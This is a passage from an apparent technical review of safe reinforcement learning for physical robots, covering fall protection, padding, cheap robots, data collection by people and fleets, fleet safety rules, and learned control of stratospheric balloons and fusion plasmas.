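A cutoff built into the motor usually protects it from overheating. Lupu and colleagues tested theirs by loading the robot until its joints stalled and commanding the motors to keep pushing for an hour. In the cheaper version of the robot, one knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard version's stronger motors, which have an 80 °C limit, kept running, and metal heat sinks lowered their peak temperatures. Heat sinks hardly helped the cheaper motors, probably because their plastic cases trap heat.

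A thermal cutoff protects the motor, but it can make a legged robot fall, and it triggers only after heat has begun to affect performance. In the experiment with the hot arm, the success rate dropped while every joint was still running.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined several limits on a robot arm that pushed a wooden block across a table. During training in simulation, the arm lost reward whenever a sensor measured 50 newtons or more. They also adjusted every action by a correction proportional to the measured force. On the real arm, they capped the speed at 0.1 metres a second and set an emergency stop to trigger if the torque in any joint grew too large.

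Each version had ten real trials, and any collision counted as a failure, even if the block reached its target. Force sensing and the correction raised the success rate considerably, but it stayed far below the rate in simulation. Without force sensing, some policies had learned in simulation to press hard on the block and slide it, or to roll it. The sensor therefore improved how the policies moved the block, as well as limiting damage.

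### An arm that holds the learner

Researchers often hang a humanoid from a fixed frame while it learns to walk. The frame prevents falls, but it also pulls the robot back whenever it moves away from the middle. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the frame with a UR5, a common industrial arm. The arm holds the humanoid by four elastic ropes tied to its shoulders. The humanoid, ToddlerBot, is 56 centimetres tall, weighs 3.4 kg and costs less than $6,000.

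A sensor on the arm measures the pull on the ropes. In the walking task, the arm yields to horizontal pull, so the robot can move about on a treadmill while the ropes keep it upright. The arm sinks by 2 centimetres over 50,000 steps, which gradually removes the support. If the robot leans too far or pulls too hard sideways, the system stops, and the arm lifts the robot back into its starting position.

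In one experiment, a robot started with a policy trained in simulation. Researchers froze the network and adjusted only a short list of input numbers describing the robot's physics. After 20 minutes of practice, the robot walked about twice as fast as before. When they trained the whole network instead, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

Changing the support during training mattered as much as the protection. With the arm high throughout training, the robot learned to rely on the ropes and did badly once the arm came down. The robot fell so often when the arm was low from the start that the data were poor. In tests at a fixed speed of 0.15 metres a second, the vertical pull on the ropes dropped from 3.7 newtons before practice to 1.0 after it, or from about 11% of the robot's weight to 3%. The robot therefore needed little help after practice, but the tests don't show how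 often it would fall without the ropes, which stayed on throughout.

In another task, the robot hung from the arm and learned from scratch in 15 minutes to swing by moving its legs. The arm sometimes moved to amplify the swing and sometimes to damp it. The robot learned faster with either kind of movement than with a motionless arm, and amplifying the swing worked best.

The force readings are also useful safety data. The arm records how hard it had to pull at every moment, so engineers can see which steps came close to a fall, whereas a log from an ordinary frame may show only that the robot did not fall.

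The arm can carry 5 kg, which is too little for larger humanoids. For those, Hu and colleagues suggest a heavy industrial arm or an overhead crane with force sensing, and note that some industrial arms can lift hundreds of kilograms. An arm of that size could crush the learner or a technician, so it would need its own protections.

### Falling with less damage

The recovery policies on legged robots take over while a fall is still avoidable. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), built for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, takes over once a fall is inevitable. A small network uses measurements of the joints and of the body's tilt and rotation to predict, 50 times a second, whether the robot has reached that point. If so, a second policy controls how the robot lands.

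The team trained the predictor on 65,536 simulated runs with pushes, slips, delays and faulty sensors. They labelled the first two-thirds of each run before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. They excluded the stretch in between from training because nobody could say when the fall became inevitable. With the final 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, the predictor gave a warning 0.41 seconds before impact on average and misjudged 0.06% of the stable states.

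At 50 readings a second, even that 0.06% error rate would mean one false alarm every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly, and each one would make the robot throw itself to the ground unnecessarily. The simulated runs contained far more disturbances than normal walking does, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. On the real G1, gentle pushes that the robot could recover from caused no false alarms.

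The landing policy's reward penalizes force on each body part according to how costly that part is to damage. Force on the head or hands counts a thousand times as much as force on the shins and two thousand times as much as force on the torso. The researchers compared the policy with simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Response to an unavoidable fall | Average peak contact force (N) | Average peak joint torque (N·m) | Contact with head or hands |
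|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Let the joints yield slowly (damping) | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

Meng and colleagues report that SafeFall reduces contact force by 68% and joint torque by 78% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping, a response that needs no training, the reductions are 59% and 57%.

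All these figures come from simulation. On the real robot, the team used motion capture to measure the largest impulse (force multiplied by time) over any tenth of a second. SafeFall reduced it by 22% compared with damping. The reduction in simulation was similar, at 18%, although the researchers measured impulse over a much shorter interval there. Short spikes of force crack housings but may barely change the impulse. The real falls therefore support the smaller improvement in impulse but don't test the larger improvements from simulation.

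The method has a further weakness for a robot that is still learning, because the robot's gait keeps changing. When the researchers switched to a walking controller with a different gait, they had to retrain the predictor, although the landing policy still halved the peak contact force. Retraining takes only about five minutes on one graphics card, so engineers could do it between sessions, but they would also need to simulate falls with the latest policy. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which excludes stairs, where falls are often worst.

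A landing policy can also protect one part at the expense of another. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing itself with its arms. The robot learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. With a reward based on forces and joint limits, it bent its arms into a triangle that spread the load. This second policy produced the lowest contact forces in their tests, but the robot's joints hit their end stops slightly harder than when it held its starting pose.

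### Padding a humanoid

Padding can protect a robot even when an impact isn't predicted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft during slow movement and stiffens within a millisecond when struck. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a force sensor, the peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without padding, 25.8 with 6 millimetres of the material and 11.2 with 12 millimetres.

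To decide where to put the padding, the team simulated 1,300 falls caused by pushes, power cuts, obstacles and slippery ground. The hardest impacts were on the sides of the body and near protruding joints. Humanoids wrecked in earlier tests were damaged in the same places.

Without padding, the real robot broke after one or two dynamic falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. With padding, it fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage. It also survived a tumble down a long staircase and a three-metre drop. The padding reduced the median pressure at the points of impact from 19.5 to 11.3 megapascals. It did not restrict the joints, and the motors were no hotter than usual after ten minutes of walking.

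The difference between two falls and thirty is too large to be luck, but a robot can fall far more often than that while learning. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, a four-legged robot learning a narrow gait fell 204 times even with a recovery policy. An unpadded humanoid that fell as often, and broke on every second fall, would need about 100 repairs. Nobody knows whether the padding would last for 204 falls, and Wang and colleagues have not yet tested how it ages with repeated impacts, heat and damp. The padding also leaves cameras and laser sensors exposed.

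Tests on single parts can overstate how many falls a complete robot will survive. Unpadded elbow joints survived about twenty drops from one metre before they failed, while the complete robot lasted one or two falls. A complete robot is heavier and breaks at its weakest part, which may be a circuit board far from the point of impact.

The padding also protects the surroundings. It reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals when the robot fell on its chest, and the highest pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals when its arm struck a punching bag. But the robot still weighs 42 kg, and neither test shows that it could fall on a person without causing injury.

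### Robots built to be worn out

The opposite approach is to use a robot that is cheap and quick to repair or replace. The parts of the Open Ant cost about $2,200, or $500 with weaker motors. The body and legs are 3D-printed, and a complete robot can be assembled in two to five hours without soldering. The team printed rubbery "socks" to cover the feet after walking wore holes in them, and stronger housings after some cracked.

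The design also avoids situations that would end a session. The robot's joints cannot move its legs into each other, and its standard motors are large for its weight. It can keep walking upside down after rolling onto its back, as long as its knees have their full range of motion. The task needs no resets because the rewarded direction reverses whenever the robot leaves a circle with a 30-centimetre radius. A cable supplies power, so there is no battery to recharge. When people had to step in, it was mostly to untangle the cables from the legs.

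Lupu and colleagues trained the robot from scratch with two algorithms, with five 80-minute runs for each. With the simpler algorithm, the robot walked at 2 to 4 centimetres a second after about an hour in every run. This was slow walking on a flat board, but the policy itself required no simulated experience.

Learning on the robot also avoids simulator exploits such as the foot-jittering described earlier, which would have worn a real robot's gears with no benefit. After correcting the contact model, the team commanded rapid foot movements in the simulator and checked that the robot no longer slid. Even then, the simulator ranked policies badly. Of the policies the team tried on the real robot, the one with the best simulated score came sixth.

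Avtges and colleagues went further and deliberately damaged their robot, a platform on six flexible printed struts that motors lengthen or shorten by twisting. The robot had to tilt the platform to balance a sliding puck at its centre. Halfway through a session of about 16 minutes, the researchers cut through the main spirals of three struts with bolt cutters and let the learning continue. In five repetitions, the damaged robot learned to balance the puck almost as well as an undamaged robot.

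The policy could adapt because the platform has six struts but needs only two independent movements to tilt, and because a cut strut still bends and pushes a little. A four-legged robot that lost half its motors would not have this redundancy. However, the experiment shows that a policy can adapt to sudden damage without a reset, as long as the remaining hardware can still do the task.

The same struts also changed gradually. A strut with about 80 hours of use was 12 millimetres shorter than a new one and stretched 12% further for the same turn of the motor. None broke by accident in that time. The puck could slide into a corner and stay there, which did not harm the hardware but left the robot learning nothing. When the team trained the robot to balance the puck anywhere on the platform, they therefore began with targets near the centre and moved them outwards.

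### Crashing on purpose

If a machine is cheap to repair, engineers can crash it deliberately to collect data. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) is the best-known example. They flew a small, inexpensive drone into walls, furniture and other objects about 11,500 times in 20 indoor settings. Camera images from early in each flight showed safe directions, and images from just before the crash showed unsafe ones. A network trained on both could steer the drone by comparing the views to the left, ahead and to the right. A safe controller with the Go2 policy's failure rate, mentioned earlier, would need about 32 million runs to record as many crashes.

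Training on a light drone transfers only partly to a heavier or faster machine. The images remain useful, because a chair looks the same from half a metre away whatever the drone weighs, but the distance at which the chair becomes dangerous changes. A drone that can decelerate at 3 m/s² needs 17 centimetres to stop from 1 m/s and 4.2 metres to stop from 5 m/s, so a network that learned to turn away at half a metre would turn far too late at the higher speed.

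Size also affects falls. Doubling every dimension of a robot gives it eight times the mass and twice as far to fall, so it lands with sixteen times the energy, and each kilogram of material has to absorb twice as much. The fall also lasts about 1.4 times as long, which leaves more time to react. Engineers can therefore use records from a small robot to learn which disturbances lead to a fall, but these records are less useful for predicting what will break on a larger one.

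Slow machines raise a similar problem. An arm that moves at 0.1 metres a second can touch every object on a table without being damaged, and its log will record each object's position and stiffness, but not which objects tip over or shatter only in a fast collision. Engineers can use this data to decide where a fast arm should not go, but not to set the force it may safely apply.

### How many failures are acceptable

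Researchers disagree about whether a learning robot should fail at all. Wendl and colleagues require every episode of learning to stay within the cost limit, and SafeOpt's proofs are intended to rule out even a single unsafe trial. Lin and colleagues consider training directly on real robots infeasible, partly for safety reasons.

Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania, by contrast, says he is "okay with losing a few robots" if the robot eventually succeeds in its environment. In an article by Mallon for the university's GRASP robotics laboratory, he describes a project with George Pappas, funded by a safety programme that the US National Science Foundation launched in 2023. They plan to train a robot for every problem that engineers can foresee, send it out, record the problems that they did not foresee, and train again.

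Matni's argument depends on what the project calls safety-rich data, such as a record of a four-legged robot slipping on a patch of oil. The robot learns something new about safety from that one slip, but little from an hour of walking on flat ground. Matni and Pappas want a theory for measuring how useful each record is for safety, and they planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue setting.

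The "robot kindergarten" that opened in Beijing on September 1, 2026 follows a similar idea. Tashan Technology, a Chinese maker of touch sensors, set it up with a team led by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It has separate zones for testing, learning and interaction, according to People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026). Kris De Asis, a researcher on Sutton's team who also worked on the Open Ant, told Global Times (2026) that a robot can't learn if it can't make mistakes. The newspaper reports that a robot that walks into a wall there records the collision and adjusts its next attempt.

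De Asis regards fragile hardware as an immediate bottleneck, so the joint research plan includes cheap robots that are easy to maintain, as reported in Segye Ilbo's *“로봇도 유치원 다닌다”…中 베이징에 ‘로봇 유치원’ 개원*. The evidence so far is slight. A small spider-like robot learned to move forward in about 40 minutes, but De Asis acknowledged that the task was narrow and that humanoids have to manage far more variables.

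The two sides disagree less once each specifies which harms it means. Matni accepts the loss of robots, and the Beijing team accepts collisions in a building made for them, but neither has proposed accepting injuries. The strict methods can protect people, furniture and hardware, but only from harms that engineers include in the cost functions. For example, a robot can stay within a collision limit in every episode and still wear out its gears or overheat a motor.

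There is still disagreement over whether cautious learning can find the dangers that matter. It works well when danger grows gradually, as when a robot drives a little closer to a cabinet on each run. But a robot can hit a patch of oil without warning, and one that never slips may never learn how to avoid slipping. Losing a few robots, however, reveals only the more frequent hazards. By the same calculation as for safe trials, a hazard that turns up once in 1,000 hours could stay hidden for 3,000 hours. Matni expects repeated cycles to eventually collect all the data needed, but nobody can tell from the records alone when the last unknown hazard has appeared.

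Where failures happen matters more than how many there are. In the Beijing building, engineers choose the walls, the floor and who may enter. Matni's robots would encounter unforeseen problems in the field, where one might fall on someone. De Asis also wants robots to keep learning after deployment, but a robot that learns from collisions in a family's kitchen could hit a child.

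## Data collection by human operators and robot fleets

A person wearing a camera can collect data in a family's kitchen without the risks of letting a robot learn there. Companies therefore pay people to produce much of the data used to train robots, and let the robots practise where a mistake does little harm. Both methods yield far more data than a learning session on one robot, but most of it shows how to complete a task rather than where the safety limits are.

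### Remote operation

In teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls and the robot copies the movement. In the usual process, as the newsletter Construction Physics describes it, a computer records the robot's state and camera images while the operator does a task such as folding a shirt or pouring water. Training software then has a neural network predict the operator's next movement from one moment of the recording, and adjusts the network according to the error. This is imitation learning, which uses no reward or trial and error, but many teams use the resulting policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

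The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One robot working eight hours a day would need more than a year to record that much, and every hour takes up an operator's time.

Recordings of people operating a real robot include the robot's delays, and they can include motor currents and temperatures if engineers log them. Operators sometimes fail, but their failed attempts rarely reach a training set, so the data mostly shows successes. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a fleet of up to 96 two-armed robots, six operators completed about 81% of 600 attempts at five tasks. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents 336.6 hours of demonstrations for another fleet, all of them successful. If those operators failed about as often, roughly one attempt in five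 is missing from the data.

Engineers have good reason to leave out failures, because a network trained on bad movements learns to repeat them. But some of the rejected recordings may be the most useful for safety. Construction Physics mentions accidents in which operators forget that they are controlling a robot and make a sudden movement that it can't handle. Engineers could use a log of such an accident to find which command exceeded the hardware's limits. Operators may also use too much force in a successful demonstration without noticing, because they often can't feel what the robot touches.

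In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) confirm that records of failures and near misses during contact are scarce. They give this as one reason safety lags behind in general-purpose robot policies.

### Wearable devices and head cameras

Data is cheaper to collect without a robot. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, using cleaners who wore cameras under their cap brims. It planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Other companies have people do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like a robot.

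X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, has published a detailed account of its wearable system. As Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *XRZero-G0*, describe it, collection has five steps:

1. The operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and a backpack computer, and holds a mechanical gripper in each hand.
2. The headset tracks the grippers to within about 4 millimetres, while cameras on the head and both wrists record 30 images a second.
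3. Software discards blurred images and calculates whether the robot's joints could follow each movement. It removes segments that would exceed a joint limit or risk a collision between parts of the robot.
4. Engineers replay a random sample of the remaining movements on the real robot.
5. The team divides the recordings into short steps and describes each in words.

Up to 85% of the data pass these checks. Operators recorded as many as 93 episodes an hour, and the dataset covers more than 2,000 hours and 3,000 tasks. A simple task took 15 seconds with the wearable system and 35 seconds by remote operation with a linked pair of arms.

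The third step deletes segments in which a natural human movement would take the robot past its limits. Engineers could instead keep these segments, labelled as examples of what the robot must not try, although the violations are computed and not real accidents.

Other information is never recorded. *XRZero-G0* names motor delays, friction and joint limits as properties that a policy has to learn from the real robot. Motor heat is also missing from the recording. If a person holds a heavy pan for five minutes, the video looks the same at the end as at the start, but a robot's shoulder motor would keep getting hotter. Some handheld grippers have fingertip force sensors, which measure how hard the person presses but not how hard a robot's motors would have to work.

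### Ten human episodes for each robot episode

In X Square Robot's best-known result, a policy trained mostly on data from the wearable system matched or came close to one trained only on robot data on five tasks. The first policy used 500 episodes from the wearable system and 50 from the robot, while the second used 500 robot episodes recorded by remote operation. With one of the networks the team tested, both policies folded a towel in 87.5% of attempts and picked up bananas in 75%.

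Wang, Pu and colleagues estimate that a human-collected episode costs about a twentieth as much as a robot episode. At that price, the mixed dataset costs as much as 75 robot episodes, or 15% of the cost of the original 500. Help Net Security's *X Square Robot open sources its robot-free data collection framework* reports that the ratio reduces the need for robot data by up to 20 times, but in the experiment the need fell tenfold, from 500 episodes to 50. The article rightly limits the result to the tasks measured.

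The team compared how often the policies completed a task, but did not compare forces, collisions or near misses. As in the MANIGUARD tests described earlier, similar success rates are weak evidence of similar safety.

Using fewer robot episodes also makes the data less likely to include a rare hardware problem. Suppose a motor stalls in one robot episode in a hundred. A set of 500 robot episodes has a 99% chance of including at least one stall. A set of 50 has only a 39% chance, and the 500 human episodes don't raise it because they can't include a stall.

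### Fleets that practise by themselves

A fleet can collect data without an operator steering each robot. Google ran an early fleet around 2016, with a group of arms that practised grasping and a system that scored each attempt. The 96-robot fleet is much larger. Its robots start with a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, then work independently. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table afterwards. Operators also monitor the robots' safety.

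On one day, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box. In tests on two robots that had collected no training data, the success rate rose from 79.2% before this practice to 98.3% (118 of 120 attempts) after it.

The learning method uses failures to find where the policy is weak. When an attempt fails, the software takes a stretch of up to three seconds from the recording, ending a third of a second before the recording does. It finds the ten successful attempts that contain the most similar stretches and trains the policy more often on what the robots did in them. The policy learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In a smaller test with 16 robots, the success rate reached 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it, which was lower than the starting policy's rate.

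The system uses failed attempts only as temporary search queries and never trains on their actions. If a fault interrupts an episode, the system discards that episode. During the day with 96 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* counted 30 faults, nine of which began in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors. The incident log shows when each fault began and how long it lasted, but engineers would need the discarded episode to learn which movement preceded a joint fault. Saving the last minute of data on the robot itself would solve this with little overhead.

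### Reinforcement learning from failures and corrections

Wang, Li and colleagues keep far more of their failures. They used a fleet of 16 two-armed robots to improve a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking shelves, making tea and mixing cocktails. Before the fleet started, they trained the policy on 652.5 hours of older recordings:

| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 336.6 |
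| Successful attempts by earlier policies | 88.8 |
| Failed attempts by earlier policies | 39.2 |
| People deliberately exploring ways to fail | 187.9 |

About a third of the material therefore shows failures, most of them deliberate. This is gentler than crashing a drone on purpose, because a person decides how each failure happens.

The robots then practised for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours. A person could take over when necessary, and the system stored the corrections along with the robots' own actions. The reward was 1 if an attempt ended in success and 0 otherwise. The value network, here called the critic, scores each action by how likely it is to lead to success. A second network predicts how the critic's scores are spread over the actions recorded in a given situation. The target for training the critic is

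$$y = r + \gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}\big(V(s')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward during the next $H$ steps (one second of movement), $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $V(s')$ is the predicted spread of scores there. $\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}$ picks the score that a fraction $\tau$ of the recorded actions do not exceed.

Suppose the robot is holding a teapot, and the log contains ten actions from similar moments. The critic scores eight of them at 0.2 and two at 0.9. The average score is 0.34, but with $\tau=0.9$ the target uses the higher score, 0.9, on the assumption that the robot can learn to choose one of the better actions. When the predicted scores are widely spread, the algorithm lowers $\tau$ to make the target more cautious.

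The average score over the eight tasks was 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations, 0.88 after training on all the older recordings, and 0.95 after the fleet's practice. The four longest tasks averaged 0.91 after practice. That figure is an average over the steps of a task, with half marks for a small flaw or a single retry. If a task had six steps and each succeeded 91% of the time independently, only 57% of attempts would succeed at every step.

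Using failures this way improves reliability more directly than safety. An attempt that runs out of time and one that ends with a broken glass both receive a reward of 0. An attempt that a person rescues can still receive 1, which can inflate the critic's scores, as Luo and colleagues warned. A separate cost for breakages and rescues, as in the constrained problem at the start, would distinguish these outcomes. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model execution safety.

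### The operating rules of a fleet

A fleet needs rules for where its robots may go and who can stop them. Google DeepMind published its rules in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes 53 mobile and stationary robots that recorded 77,000 task attempts over seven months in four office buildings, where people were also moving about.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Force | A robot pauses if the force on its joints exceeds a threshold |
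| Area | Each robot stays within set boundaries |
| Supervision | One person watches three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones |
| Line of sight | Someone must be able to see every robot unless a barrier surrounds its workspace |
| Stopping | A physical emergency button disengages any robot immediately |
| Objects | Staff remove objects that a robot could not handle safely |

The list of safeguards includes a force limit but not a speed limit, which would reduce the peak force of a collision. A force limit takes effect only after contact has begun. In the earlier example of a 5 kg arm hitting a table, the force peaks about 35 milliseconds after the first touch, too soon for a supervisor to press a button.

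A language model proposed tasks for the fleet based on what the robot's camera showed, under written rules against involving people or animals, touching sharp or electrical objects, or lifting anything heavier than a book. A second query to a language model then accepted or rejected each proposal. In a check of 259 proposals, 31 were unsafe or impossible. The filter caught 17 of these, and the 14 it missed were all tasks for a human operator, who refused to carry them out. The filter also rejected 28 acceptable proposals.

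The researchers also set up five scenes with sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. With the written rules in both steps, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed were still unacceptable. Ahn and colleagues conclude that some human supervision remains necessary.

A simple scripted routine for picking up objects made most of the attempts and succeeded in only 21% of them, which left about 58,000 failures. But a missed grasp provides little information about danger. The rules also kept the fleet away from knives and electrical equipment, so the data contain almost nothing about handling them.

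### Turning one real failure into simulated practice

A single failure is usually too little to retrain a large network, and repeating it on the robot may be dangerous. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, use it as a template for simulated practice. Their robot plans with a network that predicts how an action will change the arrangement of objects, such as whether a cup will still be in a box after the robot pushes the box onto a shelf. If the cup falls out, the program goes through these steps:

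1. It compares the predicted arrangement with the real one and registers a failure.
2. It rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action. If the simulated cup also falls out, the network's prediction was at fault. If not, the program attributes the failure to the sim-to-real gap and does not learn from it.
3. It generates 20 varied scenes with the same relations between objects as before the failure.
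4. For each scene, it looks for a version of the action whose outcome the network is unsure about.
5. It simulates these actions and retrains the network on the results.

The program measures uncertainty by entropy. If the network gives an outcome a probability $p$, the entropy is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The entropy of the network's prediction is 0.69 when it considers both outcomes equally likely, but only 0.06 when it is 99% sure. The program therefore runs its 20 simulations where the network has the most to learn. It adjusts all the scenes and actions together using Stein variational inference, which keeps them from becoming nearly identical.

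In a simulated task of organizing a table, the original network succeeded in 11% of 300 trials. Adding 2,000 untargeted examples to its training raised this to 16%, while 20 targeted ones raised it to 86%. On a real robot, the success rate was about 80%, with ten trials for each number of objects.

The method works only for failures that the simulator can reproduce, which excludes those caused by the sim-to-real gap, other people's actions, broken parts or gradual wear. The simulator also uses preset friction values for each type of object, so the method would be of little help with a cup that slid because the shelf was wet.

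### Collecting safety data before robots are safe

Records from robots at work should eventually become the largest source of data. A computer logs what happens while the robot does its job, and engineers use the log to train the next policy. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, is trying this at a chocolate factory. But Construction Physics points out that very few AI-controlled robots do real work so far, and those that do tend to repeat the same movements under similar conditions.

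Deepak Pathak, who heads the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that there is a "chicken-and-egg problem" because robots must already be useful before their work can supply good data. The problem is worse for safety. An unreliable robot can practise packing boxes behind a barrier, but a robot has to be fairly safe before anyone lets it into a home. The ways it might hurt a toddler or trip over a pet are hard to discover anywhere else.

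The proposed approaches all work in stages. People can first record tasks in homes without a robot, and simulators can add variety. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation, more than the largest open robot dataset contains, but only with rigid and jointed objects. Robots can then practise behind barriers, and later in shared offices with force limits, screened tasks and a supervisor in view. They can next take on narrow jobs such as packing chocolates. Robots can use failures from each stage to practise in simulation before moving to the next.

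Engineers still have to decide when a robot may move to the next stage. A fleet helps by gathering evidence quickly, as when the 96 robots logged 660 robot-hours in one day. If a fleet worked that long without injuring anyone, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate would still be about one per 220 robot-hours, or about one a month for a household robot working eight hours a day. More injury-free days would lower this bound, but only for the same task in the same surroundings, so packing more phones would not show how the robot behaves when a child grabs its arm.

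## Records from plants and outdoor machines

Some policies trained in simulators have successfully controlled real balloons, fusion machines and a robot crossing a city. These cases are the best evidence that training in simulation can be enough, because several of the machines are at least as hard to predict as a slippery floor.

### Balloons and recorded winds

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A Loon balloon could only rise or sink, so it steered by moving to a height where the wind blew the right way. The controller had wind measurements only from where the balloon was or had just been, and forecasts for everywhere else could be wrong.

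Bellemare and colleagues trained a controller for these balloons and described it in *Nature* in 2020. According to Osprey's independent commentary, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, they used historical records of global winds and added random noise to cover the range of winds that could plausibly occur, a form of domain randomization built around real measurements. In the company's own account, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020) reports that the network learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight and that Loon wrapped it in a separate safety layer.

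In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and a second nearby with its conventional controller. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and almost 3,000 flight hours. The balloons with the learned controller spent more time within 50 kilometres of their target and used less power. Loon then adopted the controller for normal operations. The company closed in 2021.

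The Pacific flights were all near the equator, where opposing winds stay within a balloon's altitude range for months at a time. Osprey adds that wind disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped during the tests, and that the system might do worse elsewhere. Failures also had mild consequences, since a balloon that drifts out of range interrupts service but doesn't break. The more serious dangers were an empty battery and excess pressure, and Candido does not report how often the safety layer intervened.

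A later simulation study provides some evidence about the battery. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Loon's learned policy with a controller that uses a model of the balloon to plan 12 hours ahead, using 10,000 simulated two-day flights for each.

| Average per simulated flight | Planning controller | Loon's learned policy |
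|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km of the target | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Violations of the power limit | 8.7 | 22.1 |

In this simulator, a violation occurs when a safety rule blocks the pump that makes the balloon sink because the battery is too low. The learned policy therefore relied on the rule more often than the planner did. Pasetsky and colleagues point out that earlier studies had shown gains only over simple hand-written rules, so the success over the Pacific did not show that reinforcement learning was the best method.

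The two controllers performed equally well when forecast errors were about three times their usual size, and the learned policy did better when the errors were larger. The planner uses its wind estimate as if it were correct, however unreliable it is. The learned policy limits very large wind readings before using them, which may explain why it did better when errors were large.

### Fusion plasmas

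A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable, because any small vertical shift grows until the magnetic coils correct it.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland with a vessel only about 51 centimetres wide. In one experiment the plasma was unstable, with a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected shift of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to 11 centimetres within 5 milliseconds, too quickly for a human supervisor to step in.

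The magnetic forces follow well-known equations, but the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution vary between experiments. The team varied these quantities during training, within ranges taken from earlier TCV experiments. They also used measurements from the machine to set the delays and noise in the simulated sensors and power supplies.

The researchers knew the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they ended a simulated run with a large penalty whenever it reached one of them. They also used a penalty to avoid a hardware fault. When the current in a coil changes direction, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero output if the controller commands too little voltage. Penalizing currents near zero trained the policy to use a higher voltage when the current passed through zero.

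In each experiment, a conventional controller first formed the plasma. The network, which was not adjusted after training, then took over all 19 coils and sent new commands 10,000 times a second. In the basic test, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 centimetres, against a target of 2 centimetres. A policy also worked under external heating, although the simulator did not model how heat moves through the plasma. Varying the pressure during training was apparently enough to cover the effect.

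The same approach was less accurate at first on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested their policies in the final part of other scientists' experiments. The policies controlled the plasma from the first attempt, but in one experiment the heating was stronger than in the reference case, and the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall. The team then trained new policies with temperature and density profiles measured in experiments. These policies kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target, even when the heating changed quickly.

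In August 2026, Xing, Ma and colleagues in China reported machine tests in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. They counted 95 disruptions, or sudden losses of the plasma, in 251 earlier experiments. Loss of vertical control caused 77% of the disruptions and can put severe loads on the machine's structure.

Xing and colleagues rebuilt their simulator from recorded experiments and updated its plasma model every 10 milliseconds, but the physics alone was not accurate enough. When they replayed one experiment with the ordinary controller, the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped control, while the real plasma had only oscillated. They had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.3 and add noise to reproduce the real behaviour.

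The learned policy then kept the plasma stable in more than ten real experiments. It controlled the machine only during a set period, and the ordinary system ran it before and after. In the experiment the paper shows in most detail, this period lasted 0.2 seconds. The plasma stayed close to its target for the first half, but in the second half its current fell and its position drifted and oscillated more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between their model and the plasma.

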